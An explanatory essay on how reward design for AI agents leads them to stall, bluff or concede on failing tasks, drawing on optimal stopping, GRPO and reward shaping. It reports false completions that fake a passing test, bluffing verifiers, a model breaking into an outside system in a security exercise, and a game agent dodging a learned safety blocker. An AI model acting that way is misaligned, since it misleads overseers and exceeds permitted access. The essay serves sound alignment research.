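# Teaching AI agents when to give up on a failing task without rewarding stalling

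## What counts as giving up or stalling, and when is giving up right?

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most agents today are language models that use tools to do things like run commands and open files, and they look at each result before choosing the next action. People give agents tasks that last for hours, and some of those tasks go badly. The agent may lack something it needs, the work may be too hard for it, or it may have made an early mistake and never recovered. At some point more work will probably not be worth the effort, and the agent should stop and admit that it has failed.

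Whether an agent admits failure or stalls depends a good deal on its reward, the score that training attaches to each outcome, because training makes highly scored behaviour more frequent. If honestly admitting failure scores no better than running out the clock, training won't encourage it. If it scores too well, training produces an agent that quits whenever the work gets hard. Other fields have studied similar problems for longer. Statisticians have asked since the 1940s when to stop collecting costly observations, and their work led to a branch of probability called optimal stopping. Chess programmers have had to decide when an engine should resign, and economists have studied how to pay a manager who knows before anyone else that a project is doomed.

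### One task, four endings

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass in a program that fetches invoices from a payments service. The agent finds and fixes a real bug, but when it reruns the test, the payments service returns an access-denied error. The service requires a secret key (a credential), and nobody has put the key on the agent's machine.

A run is everything from the request to the agent's last action. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, calls a run an "episode" and its record a "trajectory". *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) treats that record as a list of steps, each with a thought, an action and a result. It measures a run's length in steps and also counts the tokens used, which are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. After the run, a verifier checks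 whether the agent did the task. Here the verifier is the test itself, and the simplest reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails.

The run can end in success if, for example, the agent finds the key in a password store it has permission to use and the test passes. It can end in a concession, where the agent stops and says that it did not do the task. A good concession here would describe the repaired bug and name the missing key, which someone could then supply in a minute. The run can also end in a timeout, where the agent reaches its limit on steps, tokens or time without giving an answer. Such limits are common. RepairAgent, a system for fixing Java bugs, stops at 40 steps, and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, stops at 100. Finally, the run can end in a false completion, where the agent claims a success it did not achieve.

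A false completion can be a lie or an honest mistake. The agent might replace the call to the payments service with a canned invoice, so that the test passes although the program still cannot fetch anything. It might announce a fix while the test is still failing, which the verifier will catch. Or it might submit a repair that looked right on all the evidence it had but was wrong. The reward for a false completion depends on how strict the verifier is. For OpenHands, *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* counts a run as successful if the patch, the proposed change to the code, passes the tests. A RepairAgent patch that passes is only "plausible", and becomes "correct" once a person has confirmed that it has the same effect as the developers' fix.

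Data on failed runs can contain no concessions. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) sorts 47 failed runs of a coding agent into 29 in which the agent submitted a patch and 18 in which it hit its step limit. It has no category for runs in which the agent said it could not do the job.

A reward can encourage an agent to give up only if the agent has a way to do so, and sometimes it doesn't. In a 2026 case that SecurityWeek reported from an account by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a model in a security exercise made its own task impossible by giving its target machine a network address that clashed with another machine's. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the setup blocked the exit. The model then broke into an outside company's system, which it thought was part of the exercise, and the run ended only when it had used up its allotment.

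### Three kinds of failure

The missing key makes the invoice job an infeasible task, meaning no agent could complete it with the tools and information given. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) separate feasibility, which depends only on the task and its environment, from success, which also depends on the agent. One of their examples is a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed.

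Proving that a task is infeasible takes work, even for people who designed it to be infeasible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had several models solve each task, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. Human checkers reviewed 283 of the resulting tasks and agreed that over 94 percent were infeasible, so a resourceful agent might have managed up to 6 percent of them. Several models still gave correct answers without the necessary tools, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the datasets.

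A beyond-capability task can be done, but not by this agent. For example, the bug might be a timing fault between two processes that this model never tracks down, though a stronger model or an experienced engineer would find it within hours. In an unlucky attempt, the agent can do the task but this particular run went wrong. *Executable Prefix Values* is useful evidence on such runs because it covers only tasks that the agent passes between 25 and 75 percent of the time. The method replays each failed run from different points, with many continuations, to measure how often the agent can still succeed. The decisive step came at a median of 28 percent of the way through. It fell within the first five steps in four of the 47 runs, and it was never the last step. The median run lasted 75 steps, so a typical run spent most of its steps after the decisive one, when a fresh start would have had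 about an even chance of success.

The right response depends on why the agent is failing. If the task is infeasible, the agent should report the obstacle so that someone can remove it or drop the request. If the task is beyond its capability, it should hand the work over with its notes. If the attempt was unlucky, it should start again. An agent that confuses these cases might keep restarting when a required key is missing, or report a bad run as an impossible task, which may keep anyone else from trying.

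*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of situations in which an agent should hold back, distinguishes reasons to stop that the agent can detect before it calls any tool from reasons that appear only as it works. An agent can detect a missing tool early by comparing the request with its list of tools, and the correct response in the benchmark is to acknowledge the gap while planning rather than deliver an approximation. The missing key becomes apparent only after the agent has started. Chen and colleagues use the word "trap" for tasks like this, where the input looks usable until the agent reads something that blocks it, and it is proper for an agent to begin such a task before giving up. For other tasks, nobody knows whether success is possible. In its 2026 technical report on an incident involving its agents and the company Hugging Face, OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 in one security evaluation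 that no model had ever solved, which include both infeasible tasks and very hard ones.

### Why persistence and stalling can look the same

When a coding agent at its fiftieth step opens one more file before running the test again, the log of that step may not show whether the agent is making progress. It may have narrowed the fault to a single function and be five steps from a fix, or it may have run out of ideas and be continuing only because its reward makes stopping no better than continuing.

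Stalling means continuing a run because delay is rewarded, even though the expected benefit of further work doesn't justify the tokens it uses. A log records neither that expected benefit nor the reward for delay. An agent that continues because it overestimates its chances of success wastes just as many tokens, but it isn't stalling. More accurate forecasts would correct that agent's behaviour, while a stalling agent's behaviour changes only when the reward does.

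The length of a run is weak evidence that an agent is failing, though it is the obvious thing to measure. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compares successful and failed runs of three coding agents on two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults from open-source projects. Failed runs were longer every time, by 12.6 and 18.5 percent for SWE-agent and by 31.0 and 82.5 percent for OpenHands. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) finds the same pattern across its agents, with gaps from 14.0 to 111.9 percent, but traces it to task difficulty, since hard tasks produce long runs whatever the result and agents fail on them more often. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the agents that succeeded took 10 percent more steps on average than those that failed. *Failure as a Process* (2026) credits this reversal to Mehtiyev and Assunção and reports that it is based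 on 9,374 runs.

The comparison is enough to show that stalling can't be identified by how long an agent runs. But it compares different agents, so the result may partly reflect that thorough agents are better overall, and it doesn't establish that any one agent does better on its longer runs.

An agent deciding whether to give up can make two kinds of mistake. A false stop ends a run that would have succeeded, and a false continue goes on with a run that will fail. (Cheng and colleagues define their "false continue rate" more narrowly, as the share of infeasible tasks that the agent wrongly judges feasible.) In their example of a payment task with no payment tool, an agent that stops at once uses less than a tenth of the tokens of one that carries on and fails. False continues are easier to detect because the run eventually fails, whereas nobody sees how a falsely stopped run would have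 ended. Counting false stops requires resuming abandoned runs, which takes substantial resources, so records of ordinary use probably understate them.

### The stopping rule

An agent should continue while the expected gain from further work exceeds the cost of that work. Both quantities lie in the future. The forty steps that the agent has already taken are gone whichever way it decides, and they matter only for what they have revealed about the task; people find this hard to accept, as experiments on sunk costs have found. In symbols, if *S* is what the agent gets by stopping now, *c* the cost of the next piece of work and *V* the value of being in a given position and deciding well from then on, then

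*V*(now) = max { *S*, E[*V*(next)] − *c* },

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen next. The agent stops when *S* is the larger.

A small example shows the rule at work. Let a task be feasible with chance 0.6. Each attempt at a feasible task succeeds with chance 0.3, an attempt costs 0.05, success is worth 1 and stopping is worth nothing. "Feasible" here means feasible for this agent, so the other 0.4 covers infeasible and beyond-capability tasks alike; they call for different reports, but both have a success chance of zero. After *n* failures, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the task is feasible as

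0.6 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.6 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.4),

and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0.3 times that.

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is feasible | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Worth 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.180 | yes |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.154 | yes |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.127 | yes |
| 3 | 0.340 | 0.102 | yes |
| 4 | 0.265 | 0.079 | yes |
| 5 | 0.201 | 0.060 | yes |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.045 | no |

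The agent should make a sixth attempt and stop if that fails. An agent that follows this policy from the start succeeds in 53 percent of runs, with an average of 4.2 attempts and a net value of 0.32 per run. An agent that continued for up to 40 attempts would succeed in almost 60 percent of runs but lose 0.30 on average, because it would lose 2 on every hopeless task.

Even the best policy makes both kinds of mistake. When it stops, there is still a 15 percent chance that the task was feasible and that more attempts would eventually have succeeded. It also makes six attempts at every impossible task. We can't judge a stopping rule by whether it ever quits too soon, because only a rule that never quits can avoid that mistake entirely.

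If attempts carry no penalty, the agent never quits. Its chance of success on the next try shrinks with each failure (after twenty it is about 0.0004) but never reaches zero, so another try is always worth making. Only a timeout ends such a run. The user may be paying for every token meanwhile, but if the agent's reward doesn't include that bill, the agent has the same incentive to keep trying as if there were no bill.

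A more capable agent should often give up sooner. If the success chance per attempt rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and everything else stays the same, the agent should stop after two failures, because a strong agent's failure is strong evidence that something is wrong with the task. If the chance falls to 0.1, the agent should stop after four failures, this time because each attempt is worth so little.

### When one step ahead is far enough

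The table compares stopping now with making exactly one more attempt, which is a simplification because the agent could also plan several more. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, explains when this simplification is safe. If one more attempt is better than stopping, the agent should continue, because at least one plan beats stopping. The comparison can be wrong only when it favours stopping. Stopping is then right if the problem is monotone, a condition Chow and Robbins introduced in 1961. In a monotone problem, once stopping is better than one more attempt, it remains better at every later stage, whatever happens in between. For runs with no fixed end, the theorem needs a further condition, and it is enough that the possible gain has an upper limit and costs only accumulate.

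The example meets both conditions. Each failure lowers the chance of success on the next attempt, so an attempt that is not worth making now will not become worth making after another failure. The gain cannot exceed 1, and the cost rises by 0.05 with each attempt. Ferguson's proofreading problem has the same form. A publisher pays for each reading of a text and for each misprint left in it, and should stop when the misprints that the next reading will probably catch are worth less than the reading. In the standard version, the number of readings is fixed in advance. The number of attempts is also fixed here, because the agent learns only that each attempt failed.

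Real failures carry more information than that. Suppose the first attempt ends in "access denied", and this message is ten times as common in failed attempts at infeasible tasks as in failed attempts at feasible ones. The chance that the task is feasible drops to just under 0.10, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds drops to about 0.03. The agent should then stop after one failure instead of six, an adjustment that a fixed cap on attempts cannot make.

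The shortcut of looking one step ahead fails when the reward comes only at the end. In Ferguson's smallest example, the payoffs are 1, 0, 2, and someone who looks one step ahead sees a fall from 1 to 0 and takes the 1. An agent moving a database in three stages can make the same mistake. Suppose each stage subtracts 0.05 from the reward, and the finished move has a 0.8 chance of working and earning 1. One-step reasoning rejects the first stage because it brings no immediate reward, although the whole job is worth 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. Most long software work is somewhat like this, since reading the code and reproducing the bug bring no reward but are necessary for the fix. One repair is to compare stopping now with stopping at each fixed later time, and to continue if any later time is better. Another is to apply the rule to whole attempts instead of single steps. Neither helps if the agent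 has no idea how many stages remain.

### The retirement option and the Gittins index

The rule so far compares continuing one line of work with stopping and getting nothing. The mathematician Peter Whittle framed the choice more neatly by giving the agent a standing offer to retire, which lets it stop for good at any moment and collect a fixed reward. The agent should keep working if the reward is tiny and retire if it is huge, so at some reward in between, the two choices are equally good. That reward, called the Gittins index after John Gittins, measures what the unfinished work is worth. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) defines it the same way, by comparing an uncertain option with a certain one.

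In the example, let *h* be the chance that the next attempt succeeds and *M* the reward for stopping. Making one more attempt, then stopping if it fails, has an expected value of *h* + (1 − *h*)*M* − 0.05. The index is the value of *M* at which this equals *M*, which is 1 − 0.05/*h*. It starts at 0.72 and falls to 0.51 after three failures, 0.17 after five and −0.11 after six. With no reward for stopping, the agent quits when the index drops below zero, which is after the sixth failure, as before. A reward of 0.20 for conceding would make it quit after the fifth.

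The index is useful when there are several things to try. Scully and Terenin work through a case of Pandora's box, a search problem solved by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which the searcher pays a fee to open each closed box and may keep only one prize. In a version for a coding agent, the agent already holds a partial fix worth 10 and has two further ideas. Testing either idea subtracts 1 from the final payoff. The safe idea yields a fix worth 14 half the time, and the long shot yields one worth 18 a fifth of the time. Otherwise they yield nothing. If the agent looks only one step ahead, the safe idea seems better, with an expected net gain of 1.0 against 0.6. But testing the safe idea first and the long shot second, if needed, is worth 11.3, while the reverse order is worth 11.4. The indices give the right order, since the long shot's is 13 and the safe idea's is 12. The rule is to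 test the idea with the highest index and stop when the best result in hand beats every remaining index. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin point to cases where it grows without limit.

For an agent, this distinguishes giving up on an approach from giving up on the task. Dropping an approach because another has a higher index is ordinary good work. Giving up on the task is right only when every remaining approach has an index below the reward for stopping. The guarantee holds if the approaches are independent, meaning that work on one doesn't change the others. Two repairs to the same file are rarely independent, but Scully and Terenin describe several problems where the index does well even though the proof no longer applies.

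### When to start again

In the example, all attempts take equally long. Real attempts can vary widely in length, and then it matters how long the agent continues one before starting over. If one run in four finishes in 20 steps and the others need 400, an agent that always completes its run takes 305 steps on average. An agent that restarts whenever a run hasn't finished by step 20 needs four tries on average, or 80 steps. The gain comes entirely from the variation in length. If every run took about 50 steps, an agent that restarted at step 40 would never finish.

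Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out the general case in 1993, in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*. A Las Vegas algorithm uses chance and always gives a correct answer when it finishes, but its running time is unpredictable. If the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to restart at a fixed cutoff, which can be calculated. If nothing is known about the distribution, a universal schedule of cutoffs can be used: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each time two runs of the same length have been completed, the next run is twice that length, so most runs are short and a few are very long. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies the idea to robots searching for a path, restates the guarantee that if the best strategy takes an expected time *T*, the universal schedule takes at most on the order of *T*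 log *T*, and that no strategy without knowledge of the distribution can improve on this in the worst case.

A logarithmic factor in running time is modest in theory but noticeably raises a computing bill. In *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances*, Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007) take a middle course by using past problems to learn one restart schedule for a whole set. A company whose agents do thousands of similar jobs a day has the records to do this.

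Restarting only helps when an attempt was unlucky. A Las Vegas algorithm always finishes eventually, so its user never has to ask whether an answer exists. On the invoice task, however, the universal schedule would run forever, with longer and longer tries. An agent therefore needs both a cutoff for each try and a rule for when to stop retrying.

### What real agents lack

The calculations above need a prior, the chance before any work begins that the task is feasible, but agents aren't given one. The prior greatly affects when to stop. In the example, a prior of 0.3 means stopping after three failures, 0.6 after six, and 0.9 after eleven. Scully and Terenin state that the searcher in Pandora's box knows every cost and distribution, and learns only by opening boxes.

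A wrong prior does less damage than those numbers suggest. If the true chance is 0.6, stopping after five or seven failures instead of six loses less than 0.01. An agent that assumes 0.3 or 0.9 loses about 0.05, a sixth of the task's value. So a rough estimate is good enough if it isn't wildly wrong, and success rates on similar past tasks could supply one. Those rates will be least reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where agents most need the rule.

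The example also assumes that attempts are independent, which is harder to justify. A language model that has misread the problem once tends to misread it again, with its earlier reasoning still in context. Six failures of the same idea are therefore strong evidence that the agent is stuck, but little evidence that the task is infeasible. The agent should abandon that approach earlier than the table indicates, and be slower to report that the task is impossible.

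The example also assumes a perfect verifier, one that passes only real successes. If a canned invoice can pass the test, the agent has another option, false completion, which may earn more reward than continuing or stopping.

Finally, the theory doesn't distinguish between judging that a task is hopeless and stopping, but actual agents can do the first without the second. Chen and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-5.5 on 64 blocked tasks and gave it a way to abandon them. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84.4 percent) but responded correctly in only 26 (40.6 percent). For a response to count as correct, the agent itself had to abandon the task, give the correct reason and make nothing up, so failure to stop doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, a better estimate of the odds of success would not by itself have helped on many of those tasks, because the agent had already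 found the obstacle.

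## Why can rewards teach an agent to stall?

The agent that Chen and colleagues tested often identified the obstacle in a task but still didn't abandon the task correctly. Their experiment doesn't show why, but reward is an obvious possible cause. We can predict what an agent will learn to do on a hopeless task by adding up the reward it would get for each way the task could end.

Training adjusts the agent to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards in a run. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 for every step of delay. The discount keeps the sum finite when a run has no fixed end. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) observe that discounting is common even when a run's length is fixed, because it gives priority to early rewards.

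### Five incentives

Suppose failure carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. The penalty counts as only 0.37 if failure comes 100 steps from now, and less than 0.01 if it comes 500 steps from now. An agent that can't avoid failing can therefore make the penalty almost negligible by delaying it. A smaller penalty for giving up helps only up to a point. If that penalty is 0.2, the agent still does better by stalling if it can delay failure for at least 161 steps. The discount also makes a success worth more the sooner it comes, so an agent that stalls when it is losing will still hurry when it is winning. The incentive to stall disappears if failure earns 0 instead of a negative reward, or if there is no discount. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the return of a language model's answer as a plain sum of rewards, so training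 of that kind gives the model no reason to postpone a penalty.

Rewarding an agent for each step can produce stalling more directly. At 0.01 a step, an agent earns 5 over 500 steps. If it finishes the task at step 100 and receives 1 for success, it earns a total of 2, so it does better by not finishing a task it can do. A discount of 0.99 would limit the problem, because even an endless stream of 0.01 rewards would then be worth only 1. Pardo and colleagues saw stalling in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns a bonus for staying alive as well as a reward for moving forward. With no discount and no information about the time left, the agent learned to stay in place, where it could still collect the bonus.

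A penalty for each step removes the gain from delay, and the stopping rule needs some such penalty. But it has to be small compared with the reward for success. If success earns a reward of 1 and each step subtracts 0.01, the penalties on a 100-step task cancel the whole reward, and an agent that can quit without penalty has no reason to start. At 0.001 a step, the penalties total 0.1, so the task is worth attempting for any agent with more than a one-in-ten chance of success. An agent early in its training may succeed only once in fifty runs, in which case its attempts lose 0.08 on average while quitting loses nothing. It may then learn to quit at once and never get the practice that would have made the task worthwhile.

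A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else can teach an agent to stall. Liu and colleagues use this reward in their experiments, giving 1 for an answer that contains the correct result. A stuck agent earns 0 whether it concedes, times out or falsely claims to have finished, so any chance of a lucky success makes stalling, gambling or bluffing better than conceding. For example, if the verifier wrongly passes one bad patch in twenty, submitting a patch that the agent knows to be bad earns 0.05 on average.

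Taking risks becomes more attractive as a deadline approaches. In an environment that Pardo and colleagues built, a car is stuck in a slow queue and earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches an exit nine places ahead. Waiting moves it up one place half the time. Overtaking moves it up one place 80 percent of the time, but 10 percent of the time it causes a crash, which ends the run. With two steps left, a car one place from the exit should wait first and overtake only if that fails. This succeeds 90 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for overtaking first. With one step left, it should overtake, because that succeeds 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for waiting, and a crash earns the same 0 as a timeout.

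Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many developers use to train language models, makes this worse. It has the model attempt each task several times and scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose that out of eight attempts at a feasible task, two succeed and earn 1, while five fail, one concedes, and all six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the concession scores 0.25 below it, the same as the failures, and training makes conceding less likely. On an infeasible task, all eight attempts earn 0 and none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from them, even if one of them conceded.

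GRPO also divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to a rare success. When four attempts out of eight succeed, each success scores 1. When only one succeeds, it scores about 2.65. Training therefore reinforces a lucky gamble especially strongly when the task is nearly hopeless.

Leniency towards timeouts creates the remaining incentive to stall. If a timeout earns 0 while a wrong answer and a concession each earn −1, a stuck agent scores higher by stalling until it times out. A designer might reasonably hesitate to punish timeouts, because a run that hits its limit hasn't produced a wrong answer and may have been going well.

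### Ordering the endings

The table applies each of these rewards to a hopeless task with a 500-step limit. The agent can concede immediately, stall until the limit, or use one step on a bluff that the verifier passes one time in twenty.

| Reward | Concede | Stall | Bluff | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for success, −1 for any failure, discount 0.99 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.90 | stall |
| 1 for success, plus 0.01 per step | 0 | 5 | 0.06 | stall |
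| 1 for success, minus 0.01 per step | 0 | −5 | 0.04 | bluff |
| 1 for success, 0 otherwise | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | bluff |
| 1 for success, 0 for a timeout, −1 otherwise | −1 | 0 | −0.90 | stall |
| 1 for success, 0 for a concession, −0.1 for a timeout, −0.5 for a false completion | 0 | −0.10 | −0.43 | concede |

The per-step penalty makes the agent end the run quickly, but it does so by falsely claiming completion, because the penalty doesn't depend on how the run ends. Only the rewards in the bottom row make concession the best choice. They rank success first, then concession, then timeout, then false completion.

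An agent will keep working only if success earns enough more than conceding. If success earns 1 and conceding earns *s*, further work with a success chance *p* and a penalty *c* is worthwhile when *p*(1 − *s*) is greater than *c*. With a penalty of 0.05, the agent needs a success chance above 5 percent if conceding earns nothing, 6.25 percent if it earns 0.2, and 25 percent if it earns 0.8.

An agent will stall until time runs out unless conceding earns a higher reward than timing out. If later rewards are discounted, the safest choice is to set the reward for conceding at 0 or above and the reward for timing out below 0. Discounting moves a delayed negative reward closer to 0 but never above it, so stalling until the timeout is worth less than conceding immediately, however long the run lasts.

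Suppose an agent at its last step has a patch it knows is bad and no time to write another. Unless a false completion scores below a timeout, submitting the patch is always better, since the verifier might pass it. The required gap depends on how often the verifier passes bad work. If it does so with chance *q* and a timeout earns *t*, a false completion must earn less than (*t* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). With a timeout at −0.1, that limit is about −0.16 when the verifier passes one bad patch in twenty and −0.375 when it passes one in five.

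The penalty can't be too large, because it also applies to honest mistakes. If a correct patch earns 1, conceding earns 0 and a wrong patch loses 0.5, an agent should submit a patch when it thinks the chance that it is right exceeds one in three. With a penalty of 2, the chance must exceed two in three, so the agent will withhold many patches that would have worked. The same calculation applies to three-valued rewards, which score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

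### Time limits

The ranking treats a timeout as a kind of failure, and whether that is fair depends on the kind of time limit. Pardo and colleagues distinguish limits that are part of the task from those that researchers impose only during training, to reset the agent often and give it more varied experience.

When the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. One of their grid worlds shows how this affects giving up. The agent has three steps. It loses 1 point for each move and nothing for staying in place, and it earns 50 points at one corner and 20 at another. An agent with a clock heads for the nearest corner if it can get there in time and otherwise stays where it is. An agent without a clock always heads for the nearest corner, and loses points on moves that can't succeed. It makes this error because it estimates the value of each square from the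 value of the next one, without distinguishing moves made with plenty of time left from identical moves made with none. It averages the two cases, and so gives some value to squares from which it can't reach a corner in time. This agent makes false continues because it doesn't know how much time remains, so changing its reward would be the wrong fix.

Pardo and colleagues also found this gain beyond toy problems. They report that on 19 simulated control tasks, agents given the remaining time as an input had significantly better performance and stability than agents without it, especially when future rewards were discounted little or not at all.

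A clock also lets an agent exploit the deadline. In another of their examples, the agent can wait for a reward of 0, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a penalty of 1 on every later step. An agent with a clock waits until the last step and then jumps, because the run ends before any penalties arrive. This is the best policy for the task as stated. A coding agent would have the same incentive to submit a doubtful patch on its last step if its reward didn't depend on what happened when someone used the patch.

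When the limit exists only for training, Pardo and colleagues advise against treating the cut-off as an end. The algorithm should add its value estimate for the agent's last position, as if the run were continuing, a technique called bootstrapping. With this method, a Hopper agent trained on runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

Bootstrapping is risky for an agent that can concede. If the value estimate for a stuck run is 0.2, a timeout is worth 0.2 and a concession is worth 0, so the agent has an incentive to stall that isn't in the reward itself. Pardo and colleagues point out that bootstrapping depends on reliable predictions, and predictions are likely to fail on a hopeless task that looks promising. For an agent with a real budget of steps or tokens, it makes more sense to treat the limit as part of the task, show the agent how much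 of the budget remains, and score a timeout as the end of the task.

### Survival bias

A designer can also reward delay by accident. Adding the same bonus to every step's reward doesn't change the best policy if runs never end, because every plan gains equally. But if runs can end, longer runs gain more from the bonus.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found that a family of methods for learning from demonstrations can reward stalling. These methods train a classifier to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's, and reward the agent for steps that the classifier labels as the expert's. Under one common formula, the reward is never negative, while ending the run implicitly earns 0. The agent therefore gains by staying in the run, regardless of how well it imitates the expert.

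In their worked example, the expert goes directly from a start to a midpoint to a goal. With a fully trained classifier, the move to the midpoint earns about 0.30, the move to the goal earns about 0.48, and the move back to the start, which the expert never makes, earns roughly 0. With a discount of 0.99, the expert's path is worth 0.77. Going to the midpoint, back to the start, and then through the midpoint to the goal is worth 1.06, because the agent collects the 0.30 twice. The direct path would be worth more only if the move to the midpoint earned less than about 2 percent of what the move to the goal earns, but it earns 63 percent.

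The effect also appears in their experiments, where they replaced the classifier with an untrained one that gave every step the same score, so the reward contained no information about the expert. An agent trained on Hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one that copied the demonstrations directly. Hopper mostly requires the robot not to fall over, and a reward for surviving is enough to teach that. On tasks with a simulated robot arm, where the agent had to finish quickly, the same formula failed completely even with 600 demonstrations.

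An alternative formula makes every reward negative, so the agent gains by ending the run early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias. A mixed formula can cause the same bias at the start of training. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that the classifier easily recognises the agent while it is still unskilled, so most of the agent's rewards are negative, and agents commonly end their runs early to avoid more of them.

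Their remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the run ends, instead of leaving it at 0. On the robot-arm tasks, this was enough for the agent to imitate the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* objects that a run may end in several ways, only some of which complete the task, and that this can hinder learning. The objection also applies to coding agents, because a single reward for ending the run can't rank their four endings.

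### Reward shaping and its final step

A reward that comes only at the end gives an agent little to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, has a long record of producing loops. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

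Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1. With no discount and no time limit, the agent can earn more than 100 by moving back and forth without ever reaching the goal.

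Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such faults to shaping rewards of the wrong form. In the form they recommend, the designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which measures how promising the state is. A move from *s* to *s*′ then earns an extra

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount. The agent pays back whatever it gained if it retreats. In the bicycle example, a move forward still gains 3 but a move back now loses 3, so a round trip costs 2, as it did before shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged.

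The proof needs a condition on the states in which runs end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives it by adding up the extra rewards over a run of *N* steps. The potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(*s*_N) − Φ(*s*₀).

The term for the starting state *s*₀ is the same whatever the agent does, but the term for the final state *s*_N depends on how the run ends and can change which ending is best. In Grześ's counterexample, one final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With any discount factor above about 0.1, the agent prefers the second. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops fixes this. Grześ also does this for runs that a step limit cuts off, even if the state at the cut-off keeps its usual potential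 in other runs.

Suppose a coding agent's potential is the share of tests that pass, and the agent is stuck with eight of ten passing. If the training code resets the potential to zero when the agent concedes but leaves it at 0.8 when the agent times out, timing out earns up to 0.8 more reward than conceding. A different problem arises when the potential is the negative of the distance to the goal. If it is left at −1 when the episode ends, it acts as a final penalty of 1, which discounting shrinks with every step the agent delays.

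Correct reward shaping doesn't change which policy maximizes reward. If bluffing was the best policy under the original reward, it will still be the best after shaping, so the original reward must correctly rank the ways a task can end before shaping is added.

### Tetris, CoastRunners and Road Runner

Three cases from video games often serve as illustrations of these incentives, and the evidence behind them varies in strength.

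*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program for playing Nintendo games that paused Tetris just before the piece that would have ended the game, and left it paused. The program used a short recording of a person playing to find numbers in the game's memory that tended to go up, then searched for button presses that would raise them, so it did not learn to pause from a reward. It played Tetris badly, completing no lines, perhaps because placing any piece earns a few points. A lost game would presumably have scored worse by its measure than a paused one.

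The same program also paused Bubble Bobble when its position looked bad, once for about a thousand frames. While the game was paused, the program kept searching at random for a good continuation, and when it found one it resumed play and killed three monsters. Murphy suggests that a paused game probably looked like modest progress to the program, because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, keep rising. Pausing was therefore useful in Bubble Bobble, although in Tetris it was only stalling. Murphy describes every game the program tried, so the Tetris example wasn't simply hand-picked, but it is still an anecdote, with no count of how often the pause would recur.

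OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the score does not directly reward progress through the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20 percent more on average than human players, which shows that looping earned more points than racing. OpenAI does not report how many training runs ended in this loop.

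DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. In OpenAI's account, the targets were part of the original game, and the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Either way, the agent earned a reward on every lap of the lagoon and lost nothing by repeating it.

In Road Runner, a game in which a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it, agents learn to die at a precise moment on level 1 so that they repeat part of it. They score more points there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to prevent this exploit, which they say earlier work discovered. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and blocked actions that were about to kill it, and a neural network then learned to do the blocking.

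The first version of the network worked until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, where the network apparently failed to detect the danger. Deaths rose almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight. After Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training data, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

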